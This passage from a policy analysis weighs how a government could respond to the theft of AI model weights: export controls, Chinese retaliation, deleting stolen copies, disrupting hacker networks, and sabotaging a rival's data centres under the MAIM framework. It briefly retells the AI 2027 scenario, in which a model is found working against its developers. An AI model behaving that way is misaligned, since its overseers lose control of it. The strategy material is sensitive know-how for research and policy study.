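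Export controls also work slowly if the government tightens them only after a theft. Suppose the thief in the invented case has 100,000 advanced chips on the day of the theft and buys 5,000 more each month. The victim bans all sales after four months, when the thief has 120,000, and the ban works perfectly. Without the ban, the thief would have averaged 130,000 chips over the remaining four months of the response window, so the ban reduces its computing power in that period by about 8%. If the thief rents 30,000 of its 120,000 chips in other countries, cutting off those rentals removes a quarter of its computing power at once. This would matter even if the thief never ran the stolen weights on a foreign company's machines, because it could have moved its ordinary work there to free chips at home.

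Neither measure would stop a small operation, because a spy agency surely has enough chips already to run a few copies of the model. But export controls can limit how many copies the thief runs, so they matter most if the thief wants to supply a whole economy or run thousands of copies as researchers at once.

For these reasons, controls protect better when they are in force before any theft, but American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the administration stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers and began deciding case by case. A month later an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, a more advanced type. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on his dealings with Xi in September. *US Congress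 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

Chip controls limit what a thief can do with stolen weights only while they stay in force. A president who treats them as a bargaining tool also weakens that limit, because any trade negotiation becomes an occasion to relax them.

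### How China can retaliate

China's strongest economic leverage is its control of minerals that other countries' factories need. On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to the Entity List to slow China's chip industry. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons.

A sharper exchange began in late September 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule extending existing restrictions to thousands of majority-owned subsidiaries. China responded on 9 October with broad new controls on rare earths, metals essential for powerful magnets. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of October the two governments agreed to suspend the subsidiary rule and the October rare-earth controls for a year. China had got an American export control suspended in about five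 weeks, and it would presumably retaliate in the same way against sanctions over stolen weights.

Just Security expects rare earths to be the main danger, since American AI laboratories do little business in China that Beijing could target, and the United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate the heavier rare earths. China has other ways to retaliate. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, after a security review. It also has a blacklist for foreign companies and a 2021 law that lets it penalise people who help carry out foreign sanctions. In July 2026 Uren reported that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including the open-weight models that many American companies use.

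China has objected to chip controls even when they came with no accusation of theft, as it did in July over three measures proposed for the American defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing may therefore see controls imposed after a theft as one more attempt to hold back its industry, whatever evidence Washington publishes. Just Security advises tying each step to documented conduct and stating in advance how China could get it reversed. This is sensible, but it fits distillation better than the theft of weights, which the thief can't undo.

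Retaliation can also hurt countries that took no part in the original dispute. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in the Netherlands that faced restrictions under the American subsidiary rule. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which supply simple chips for cars, and Honda had to cut production in North America. A government that wants its allies to join sanctions over stolen weights would be asking them to accept similar losses on behalf of an American AI company.

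## Cyber operations against the stolen copies and the thieves' networks

Accusations, sanctions and export controls all leave the weights on the thief's disks. A counter-cyber operation, which a government carries out in response to an intrusion, could in principle delete them. It could also stop a theft before the copying finishes, or disrupt the group responsible so that it steals less in future. A government with access to the thief's network can also choose only to monitor it. All of these options are narrower than sabotaging the rival's wider AI programme.

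### Interrupting a theft

The victim has the best chance of stopping a theft while the file is still being copied. Much of the response then takes place on the developer's own network, where it can cut the connection without anyone's permission. A cap on outgoing data can stretch the copying over days, so a developer alerted on the second day may be able to stop it when the thief has only a fraction of the file. A partial copy can still be useful, but engineers who lacked most of a model's layers would have to retrain so much of it that the theft would probably save them little.

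If the thief gets the whole file out, it may go first to a server that the thief has rented or hijacked. For a few hours, that may be the only stolen copy, and the server's owner may be willing to help. The hosting company could freeze the server, or a judge could authorise the FBI to act if the server is in the United States. Officials don't need to know who the thief is, so they don't have to wait for attribution, which takes two months in the invented case. They need only good evidence that a particular machine holds the file, and a mistake would cut off an innocent customer's server for an afternoon.

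Acting this fast takes preparation. The developer needs someone on duty at night who is authorized to call the government, and the government needs officials who can reach hosting companies at that hour. Even with this preparation, the opportunity will be rare. In the hypothetical case, the victim doesn't notice the theft for a month. By then the thief has moved the file to their own machines and, if competent, made backups.

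### Why deletion rarely suffices

Suppose the thief has five copies, and the victim knows where each one is and has an 80% chance of destroying it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Number of copies | 80% chance for each | 90% chance for each | 95% chance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
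| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |

To have a 90% chance of destroying all five copies, the victim would need about a 98% chance with each. An operation with an 80% chance against each copy destroys four of the five on average, but the thief can duplicate the remaining copy in a few hours, which undoes much of the benefit.

Real attempts would not be independent. If one administrator's account opens all five machines, the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of complete success rises towards 80%. If the first deletion alerts the thief, who then unplugs the other machines, the chance falls below 33%.

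If the thief has even one offline copy beyond the victim's reach, such as a disk in a safe, the victim can't remove the model completely. The victim usually can't find out whether such a copy exists. If officials think there is a 70% chance that it does, their chance of removing the model completely falls from 33% to about 10% (30% of 33%). After destroying all five known copies, they would still have to assume that the thief probably had a sixth.

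Deletion can still delay the thief. Suppose the thief in the invented case needs two weeks to restore the model from a backup. If the benefit arrives evenly, an operation in month four would deny the thief a sixteenth of the total benefit, while permanently destroying every copy would deny it half. If the victim could repeat the operation every month until the response window closed, the thief would lose a quarter in total. But after the first attack, the thief would probably keep a spare system ready and restore the model within hours. The thief would also keep whatever it had already gained from the model, including the software flaws it had found and any smaller models it had trained on the stolen model's answers.

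Corrupting the copies means altering them so that the model still runs but gives worse answers. The thief may then keep using a damaged copy instead of restoring a good one, and may lose confidence in the model altogether. A simple defence is to record a checksum, a short number calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. A thief that checks its copies against this number will find the damage.

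Successfully corrupting a stolen model is also more dangerous for both sides than deleting it. The victim can't predict where the thief will use the damaged model, and if no one notices the damage, some of its bad answers might reach a hospital or a weapons system.

### Watching the thief

A government that can delete stolen weights from the thief's network can usually also see how the thief is using them. It may learn how many copies exist, how many chips are running them and whether the thief has improved the model. If it sees which software flaws the model has found, it can get them fixed, which prevents some of the harm even if the weights stay in place. It has to do this sparingly, because a run of well-timed fixes would alert the thief to the surveillance.

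Like a public accusation, an operation against the copies is likely to end this access. The thief will also search its other networks for the same tools, which may expose unrelated spying, so a government can often carry out such an operation only once. In the invented case, a 33% chance of denying the thief half the benefit means an expected reduction of about 16% of the total. The thief probably also has an offline disk, which cuts that figure to about 5%. A failed attempt would also delay the thief, which raises both figures slightly. To gain this, the victim gives up what may be its only view of the stolen model in use.

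On those numbers, watching is the better choice unless the thief is about to do something the victim can't defend against. But spy agencies value their sources and can always find a reason to keep watching for another month, while the thief goes on benefiting. One remedy is for officials to agree beforehand on what would make them act, such as evidence that the thief has begun running thousands of copies as AI researchers.

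American planners had this argument in 2016, before an operation against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. An account published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, calls it the "classic debate of collect vs destroy".

### The 2016 operation against the Islamic State

In that operation, called Glowing Symphony, US Cyber Command set out to delete ISIS's files in several countries at once. Its earlier attacks had achieved little because the group's communications hubs reappeared almost as soon as a server went down. According to NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*, which draws on interviews with participants, a Marine reservist then noticed that the group distributed its material worldwide through only ten core accounts and servers. The Pentagon formed a task force in May 2016, and the operation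 was authorised in November. Operators logged in as the group's staff, deleted files and changed passwords. In a later phase, they caused slow downloads and failed logins that looked like everyday computer trouble.

Six months after the operation began, most of the Islamic State's media servers were down and it had been unable to replace them, according to three people who knew the internal reviews. The group had plenty of cash but few of the credit cards and bank accounts it needed to order new servers from abroad. A state that had stolen a model would have no trouble replacing servers, and would keep its important copies in its own buildings.

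The ten core accounts and servers were scattered around the world, on machines that also held other people's data. The task force spent months on small missions to prove it could remove the group's material without disturbing other data on the same server, such as hospital records. Because its operators chose what to delete, they could limit accidental damage. Software that spreads by itself may find more stolen copies, but it may also reach networks nobody meant to attack.

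Officials also disagreed about whether to tell the countries concerned, particularly Germany. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* reports that the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the National Security Agency argued that telling them could leak the plan. Others worried about losing the cooperation of allied police and spy agencies if they kept quiet. The Pentagon listed about three dozen countries that might be hosting the servers, notified about 15 and pursued targets in only five or six, according to The Washington Times (2017). A thief could exploit this by renting space for its backups in many countries friendly to the victim. The victim would then have to risk either a leak or a quarrel with each of them.

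Cyber Command judged the operation a success. The declassified assessment, quoted in Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim 'success' in hacking ISIS* (2020), says the operation limited the group's online efforts "by imposing time and resource costs". According to CyberScoop, the documents also show that operators struggled to collect data and vet targets, and that in at least one case the enemy nearly discovered them.

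There is little outside evidence of the operation's effects. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) cites Audrey Alexander's study of English-language extremist activity on Twitter. The activity had repeatedly fallen and recovered during 2016, but in November it dropped sharply and did not recover. The timing is consistent with the operation having caused the drop, but the group was also losing territory, and an analyst quoted by The Hill said its output would have fallen anyway because so many of its propagandists had died. NPR lists the end of the group's magazine *Dabiq* among the operation's results, but the last issue appeared in July 2016, before the operation began.

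### Disrupting the hackers

Operations against state-backed hackers usually target their tools. This can make the next theft harder, but it doesn't remove a stolen model from the thief's disks.

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter. Both systems belonged to QTFY, the contractor group that served China's security ministry and army. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable networks and devices. QTRouter relayed the hackers' traffic through hijacked devices and rented services to disguise its origin. Greig (2026) explains in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* that the programmers had written the domain names into both systems, which needed them to communicate and to check who was connecting. Once the FBI controlled the names, neither system worked.

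This came after eight years of activity. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) dates the group's first known intrusion attempt, against the Department of Energy, to May 2018 and the latest, against an American election system, to June 2026. Both attempts failed, but in 2024 the group took data from more than 300 organisations, which seizing a domain can't recover.

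The seizure also doesn't prevent the group from rebuilding. Uren (2026) points out in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the two systems were only parts of a larger one, and that QTFY had a database of nearly a decade's internet scans. The group had also moved both systems to new domain names around December 2025, so it knows how to do this. It's too early to tell how much the seizure will hamper the group.

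Two earlier cases show what can happen next. In September 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) belonging to another Chinese contractor, Integrity Technology Group. The department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* put the network at more than 200,000 devices and said the operators had tried to stop the disruption but failed. The United States sanctioned the company in 2025. By October 2026 the department was back in court to seize seven more domains behind two hacking tools, which Starks's *DOJ, FBI seize Flax Typhoon-linked hacking tools Microscan, FishHub* (2026) links to the same company. China's foreign ministry responded with a general statement that it opposed hacking and misinformation, according to AsiaOne's *US announces effort to disrupt hacking infrastructure* (2026).

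The other case is the KV-botnet, which helped Chinese hackers get into American critical infrastructure. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, tracked two of its clusters after the government's takedown of late 2023 and early 2024. The cluster that carried stolen data largely died out. The one that scanned for new targets, called JDY, had shrunk to about 650 devices by January 2024, but *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reports that it has since grown to more than 1,500. JDY used to depend on two models of Cisco router and now includes devices from many manufacturers, so a second takedown would probably be harder.

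A short disruption can be enough if the timing is right. In November 2018 Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on social media. The Washington Post reported that the cut lasted through midterm election day and about a day afterwards, and that officials wanted to stop the company from spreading doubt about the results during the vote count. A Russian news site linked to the company called the attack a failure, but said the attackers had damaged an office server and wiped rented ones in Sweden and Estonia. By 2020 Facebook was removing new networks of accounts that it connected to people from the company.

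Two days of silence were useful because one of them was election day. A stolen model has no comparable deadline, and in the hypothetical case two days are less than 1% of the response window.

### Persistent engagement

The 2018 operation was an early example of persistent engagement, a doctrine Cyber Command adopted that year. Its best-known academic advocates, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, argue that rival states are in constant contact in cyberspace and that threats of punishment do little to stop intrusions that each fall well short of war. They want the military to operate continuously in and around its opponents' networks, disrupting intrusions close to their source and forcing the hackers to spend time on their own defence. The Pentagon calls the part that takes place outside American networks "defend forward".

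The operation against the Islamic State offers some support. General Paul Nakasone, who led the task force at the start and later ran Cyber Command, told NPR that the online fight had been episodic until the task force made it continuous. Three years later, the task force's operators were still in the group's networks. This constant pressure may explain why the results lasted longer than those of earlier attacks, though the group's defeats on the ground make it hard to be sure.

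A command that is already inside an opponent's networks can also act sooner. If its access covers the networks where the thief puts the weights, it could save much of the month that the victim in the invented case spends on preparation. Approval has become quicker too. Cyber Command complained about restrictive rules during Glowing Symphony, but commanders now follow a process that favours action by default, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020).

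Critics object that the effects are brief and hard to measure. The record against Chinese hackers supports the first objection. Uren counts three disruptions of Chinese state-backed botnets between December 2023 and August 2026, and describes a cycle in which the Americans find and disrupt a network, then the Chinese rebuild it and continue hacking. The first network had run for about two years and the second for more than four before the Americans acted, which is long enough to steal a model. Supporters reply that no single operation is meant to last, and that hackers who must repeatedly rebuild have less time to steal. This is plausible, and Uren also thinks the botnets are worth disrupting.

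Measurement is a more serious problem. Officials can count the domains they seize and the accounts they lock, but not the thefts that would otherwise have happened. Supporters of the doctrine can cite a fall in intrusions as a sign that it works, and a rise as a sign that the country needs more of it. Secrecy makes this worse, because the people who know the most about an operation are usually the ones who ran it. A fairer test would be to record how long each group took to return, what it could no longer do and how much the operation cost. The KV-botnet is one of the few cases in which outsiders know even part of this.

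Continuous operations also need many skilled people. Uren writes that until recently the FBI and Cyber Command had too many other priorities to go after a criminal gang like the one that claimed in September to have hacked a federal law enforcement agency. In August the Trump administration decided to recruit private hackers to act against cybercriminals, which may free some government operators to work against foreign states.

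Persistent engagement is more promising before model weights are stolen than after. Hackers who are busy replacing their scanners and relays are less able to start a long, careful intrusion into an AI laboratory. After the theft, the thief can run the model on an isolated network that needs no scanners or relays.

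## Sabotaging the rival's AI development

If the victim can't destroy the stolen copies, it can try to cancel the thief's gain by slowing the rest of the thief's AI programme. In the invented case, the theft saved the thief eight months. Sabotage that delayed the thief's laboratories by eight months would leave them roughly where they would have been without the theft, even though they still had the stolen weights.

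Unlike deletion, sabotage doesn't require the victim to find every copy of the weights, and a data centre that uses as much power as a town is much harder to hide than a disk in a safe. A delay also has some value after the response window closes, because slowing the thief at any point helps the victim regain its lead. But the victim would be damaging things that the thief built or bought legitimately, and many of them may belong to someone else. For example, a spy agency may have stolen the weights, while the disabled data centre belongs to a cloud company that also serves banks and hospitals. The thief's government will probably treat this as an attack on its economy.

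### What the victim could damage

A government could disrupt the training of new models, use cyberattacks to disable data centres or their power supply, or physically attack the buildings.

| Target | Can the rival undo the damage? | Who would notice? | Likely harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Mostly, by returning to an earlier saved version | Perhaps nobody for weeks | Low, unless people come to rely on a damaged model |
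| Data centres or power supply, by cyber means | Within days after an outage, within months if equipment breaks | The operator at once, and soon its government | Moderate to high if other services share the building or the power |
| Buildings and power plants, by physical attack | Only by rebuilding, over months or years | Everyone | High, from deaths as well as power cuts |

Disrupting training is the easiest of these to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), points out that training results are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so engineers may blame an ordinary fault. Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation, but it also limits what the operation can achieve, because a rival that doesn't know it was attacked won't learn that stealing weights has consequences.

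An attack on a data centre's operations is harder to miss. If it causes only an outage, the operator can restart the machines, and the victim of the theft can present the attack as a limited, temporary response. An attack that breaks equipment is harder to present as temporary, because replacements may take months to arrive. Attacking the power supply is riskier than attacking the computers, because the same plant may also serve homes and hospitals.

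A physical attack could kill staff and people nearby, and the attacker could hardly deny it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are probably unnecessary, but they advise states to build large AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would not endanger residents. This is sensible advice for new sites, but many existing data centres are close to cities. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections that would help states avoid hitting data centres that only run consumer services.

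### How much time sabotage would cost the rival

The damage is roughly the share of the rival's AI computing that the victim disables, multiplied by how long the outage lasts. If the victim disables 20% for three months, the rival loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months of computing, less than a tenth of the eight months it gained.

| Share of computing disabled | Computing lost in three months | Outage needed to cancel eight months |
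|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 months | 80 months |
| 20% | 0.6 months | 40 months |
| 50% | 1.5 months | 16 months |
| 100% | 3 months | 8 months |

Even a complete shutdown of the rival's chips would have to last as long as the time the rival gained from the theft. Destroying chips sets the rival back more than switching them off, provided it can't replace them, so sabotage works better alongside export controls that make replacements hard to buy. If the rival permanently lost a fifth of its chips, it would lose the equivalent of 2.4 months of computing in the first year.

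Lost computing power is only a rough measure of lost progress. A laboratory that loses a fifth of its computers will drop its least useful work first, so its research may slow by less than a fifth. The research could slow by more if the attack came during a training run that needed most of the laboratory's chips at once.

The victim's task is harder if the rival is using the stolen model to speed up research. Suppose the rival's laboratories work one and a half times as fast with the model, and their speed is proportional to their computing power. After losing 20% of that power, they would still work 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as fast as before the theft. To return them to their earlier speed and stop the rival's gain from growing, the victim would have to disable a third of their computing power, or half if the model had doubled their speed.

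The same arithmetic applies to disrupting training runs. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. They also track its performance closely and can go back to the last good copy, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. If engineers notice the damage within a day, they lose about a day, but if they take three weeks, they lose three weeks plus the time it takes to find the cause. Cancelling eight months would take about twelve attacks that each went unnoticed for three weeks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, questions whether states could repeat sabotage that often, since each attack uses up a method and gives the target a reason to strengthen its defences.

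### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known attempt to delay a rival's strategic programme by cyber sabotage. It damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Such estimates are usually based on Iran's removal of about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. But centrifuges of that type also often failed on their own, so Stuxnet may not have broken all the ones Iran removed.

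The length of the delay is even less certain. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period of the supposed attacks. Barzashka thought Stuxnet might even have helped Iran by prompting it to protect its plants better.

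By the same measure as before, losing 11% of the machines for a year would have set Iran's enrichment back about 1.3 months. If the delay really was 18 months, most of it must have come from indirect effects, such as engineers losing confidence in their equipment and expanding the plant more slowly. That is possible, because Stuxnet hid its effects from the operators. Sabotage of AI training might cause similar distrust, but the victim of a theft could hardly count on that in advance.

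Natanz was also an easier target in one respect, because it held thousands of nearly identical machines in one place. A country's AI computing is spread over several sites, with different hardware and operators. MIRI expects that someone would notice an attack and cut the power before it reached most of the machines. Stuxnet also took years to prepare, so a government with an eight-month response window would need access to the rival's data centres before the theft.

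Stuxnet also did not end Iran's nuclear programme. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment for several years, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other sites.

### A theft and its aftermath in AI 2027

The most detailed account of sabotage in response to a theft of weights is AI 2027, a fictional scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

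China prepares well before the theft. In mid-2026 its government begins to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent and to concentrate chips at a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese leaders think they may be able to steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company would then tighten its security. They decide to wait for a better model instead of stealing the current one.

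In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain has a model by January 2027, Agent-2, that can triple the pace at which it improves its algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the model for internal use but briefs the American government on it in February. China's leaders, who have spies inside the company, order the theft of Agent-2, and the copying takes less than two hours. A monitoring agent detects an unusual transfer, which shows clear signs of a state operation, and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House.

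The president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By this time 40% of China's AI computing is at the Tianwan site. The site has no outside network connections and isolates its internal systems from one another, so attackers can't reach it over the internet, and breaking into one system doesn't give them access to the rest. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show resolve, while DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

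Before the theft, the American lead was about six months. By August it is two months, and the White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. In Beijing, some officials propose another theft and others urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. China also proposes arms control, without success. In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, and in October a committee of company and government representatives debates whether to stop using it. A pause would give up the American lead unless the government negotiated a last-minute treaty or sabotaged the Chinese project, which by then would probably require physical strikes. Both options seem extreme to the people in charge. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain continues and one in which it slows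 down.

In AI 2027, the theft does most of its harm by making the Americans feel that stopping AI development would be too risky. Its summary describes the effect as worse competitive pressure.

In a companion paper, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates that American sabotage slows DeepCent by 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December. If each figure applied to the four months before it, DeepCent would lose about 2.1 months of work over the year.

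The result depends on several assumptions, including that China isolated its main site before the theft. If DeepCent's computers had still been in ordinary commercial data centres, the first attacks might have done far more damage. Real Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot also rent computers abroad, and a guarded site in China can't protect those. But to attack them, the United States would have to damage data centres in countries that had no part in the theft.

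In the story, the Americans also have only a small advantage in AI hacking when they first attack. Dean measures the advantage by comparing the longest hacking tasks that each side's best model can complete half the time. The American model's limit is 2.4 times the Chinese model's in April 2027 and 50 times by December. In January 2025, about ten participants in a security workshop estimated that the United States would need roughly a 23-fold advantage to extend its lead by a month within three months. The group was small and was guessing about technology that did not exist, so the 40% figure deserves little confidence.

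The scenario's other important assumptions are about the governments. The victim knows about the theft almost at once, but the workshop participants put the chance that Washington would learn of a theft within a month at only 47%. Both sides also stop at moving their forces, though the writers could have had China retaliate against American power stations without changing anything earlier in the plot. The scenario shows clearly how isolation could defeat a cyber response, but it isn't evidence of how Beijing or Washington would behave.

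### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The American attacks in AI 2027 come after the theft and fail, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage would come first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper. It concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

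Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed. They could do so because large data centres are exposed to attack, and building one underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction. Each state knows this, so none makes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major AI powers are already in this situation, whether or not they recognise it.

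They describe a ladder of increasingly forceful actions:

1. Espionage against developers' staff, devices and buildings
2. Covert sabotage of training or of the chips
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unconnected with AI

Their example ladder puts the theft of model weights on the second step, alongside covert sabotage. On this view, a state that steals weights to stop a rival from pulling too far ahead has already carried out a mild form of MAIM. The victim would probably reject that description, but the thief could use it to present any retaliatory sabotage as the more serious act.

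MAIM can stay stable only if states can see enough of each other's projects to know when one has become dangerous, and each knows that the other is ready to act. They also need a shared understanding of the escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Finally, they must keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might not be deterred by threats.

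The projects must also remain vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and suggest similar understandings not to fortify data centres. This conflicts with the obvious lesson of a weight theft, which is to protect the laboratories better. Barnett and Scher observe that MAIM largely requires security strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. A developer that reached SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, would be much safer from theft but also much harder to sabotage with cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to such attacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

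### The objections and the replies

MAIM's critics doubt that states could see the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little computing. Progress may also be too fast, or spread across too many laboratories, for intelligence agencies to follow. The article says American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and attack, or they might miss a real breakthrough. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes a mistaken attack more likely, especially if each side expects the other to strike first.

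In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They add that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would improve visibility. MIRI had already called this reasoning circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect one. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but a policy of acting on poor information makes the consequences of a mistake worse. After a theft, the victim knows what the stolen model can do because it still has the original, but it knows much less about what the thief has built since.

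Another objection is that the threshold for sabotage is too vague. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI with nuclear deterrence, where an incoming missile is an unmistakable signal. AI improves in small steps, so a state could keep advancing without any single step seeming to justify an attack. MIRI adds that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do.

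Hendrycks and Khoja offer one definite red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. But a cyberattack that blacks out a country is easy to recognise, while automated research would take place inside a company's own computers and might look much like the assisted research before it. The red line may also come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, but MIRI notes that others think it could go too quickly for rivals to respond.

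Critics also argue that sabotage would delay a project too little to deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney note that the rival could rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them. MIRI's writer knew of no session in which espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes had halted development, but called the sample limited. MIRI argues that if sabotage can't stop the project, a state would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more dangerous.

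Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival carries on. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Blocking hardware is the most relevant option for a government trying to cancel the gain from a theft, because a longer disruption cancels more of the gain. For the United States, though, this mostly means export controls, which don't require sabotage. The other benefits might help slow a race over several years, but they would not cancel the eight months gained by a thief.

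The threat may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney write that, under a 2018 American nuclear policy document, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American AI dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders could reason the same way about China. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. That may happen, but a government that acted before its rival shared this view would look like the aggressor.

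### Deterring a bid for dominance and punishing a theft

The MAIM proposal doesn't fit well as a justification for sabotage after a theft, though a government might cite it as one. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, in which a state disrupts a project because it is about to become dangerous, and they distinguish this from retaliation for an attack. Sabotage in response to a theft of weights would punish something already done, so the thief couldn't avoid it by changing its mind.

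Deterrence works best when nobody has to carry out the threat. If the rival stays away from the red line, its data centres keep running and neither side suffers damage. A government that punishes a completed theft has to launch the attack and risk retaliation. In return, it delays the rival's AI development somewhat and perhaps gains a better reputation for following through, which may discourage the next thief. That reputation would help more if the government had announced the penalty beforehand.

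The two policies also depend on different information. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an act of sabotage, because the possibility of sabotage is itself the deterrent. But the saboteur does need to know which project is dangerous. To punish a theft, a government needs proof of who stole the weights, and the size or ambition of a country's AI programme doesn't prove that it stole them.

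A state usually steals a model because it is behind, and the theft brings it closer to the leader without putting it ahead. MAIM is meant to prevent any one state from gaining an overwhelming lead, and a theft that narrows the gap could make such a lead less likely. The victim would have a stronger case for preemption if it learned that the thief was using the stolen model to automate its research and was either close to overtaking everyone else or working without adequate safeguards.

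In that situation the victim could demand that the thief stop the automated research, and could promise to end the sabotage if it did. Inspectors might be able to check whether the research had stopped, but they would need access to AI laboratories, which no major power has yet granted. If the sabotage were meant only to take back eight months, the victim would have no such demand to make. It would have to decide when the thief had lost enough time, using estimates of the thief's progress that could easily be wrong by several months.

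## What past cyber conflicts, surveys and crisis exercises show about escalation

Before sabotaging anything, the victim's government has to guess how the thief's government will react. There is no earlier response to a weight theft, so officials would have to rely on evidence from past cyber operations, surveys and exercises. That evidence is fairly reassuring about spying. There is less evidence about sabotage, and the exercises on advanced AI are the least reassuring.

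### How often one operation led to another

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen have spent more than a decade cataloguing cyber operations between pairs of rival states. Their Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset records who attacked whom, how, and how severely. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Valeriano and Jensen analysed 272 operations from 2000 to 2016 and counted how many drew a cyber response within a year.

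| What followed within a year | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded cyber reply | 183 | 67% |
| A low-level reply, such as defacing a website | 54 | 20% |
| A more serious reply | 35 | 13% |

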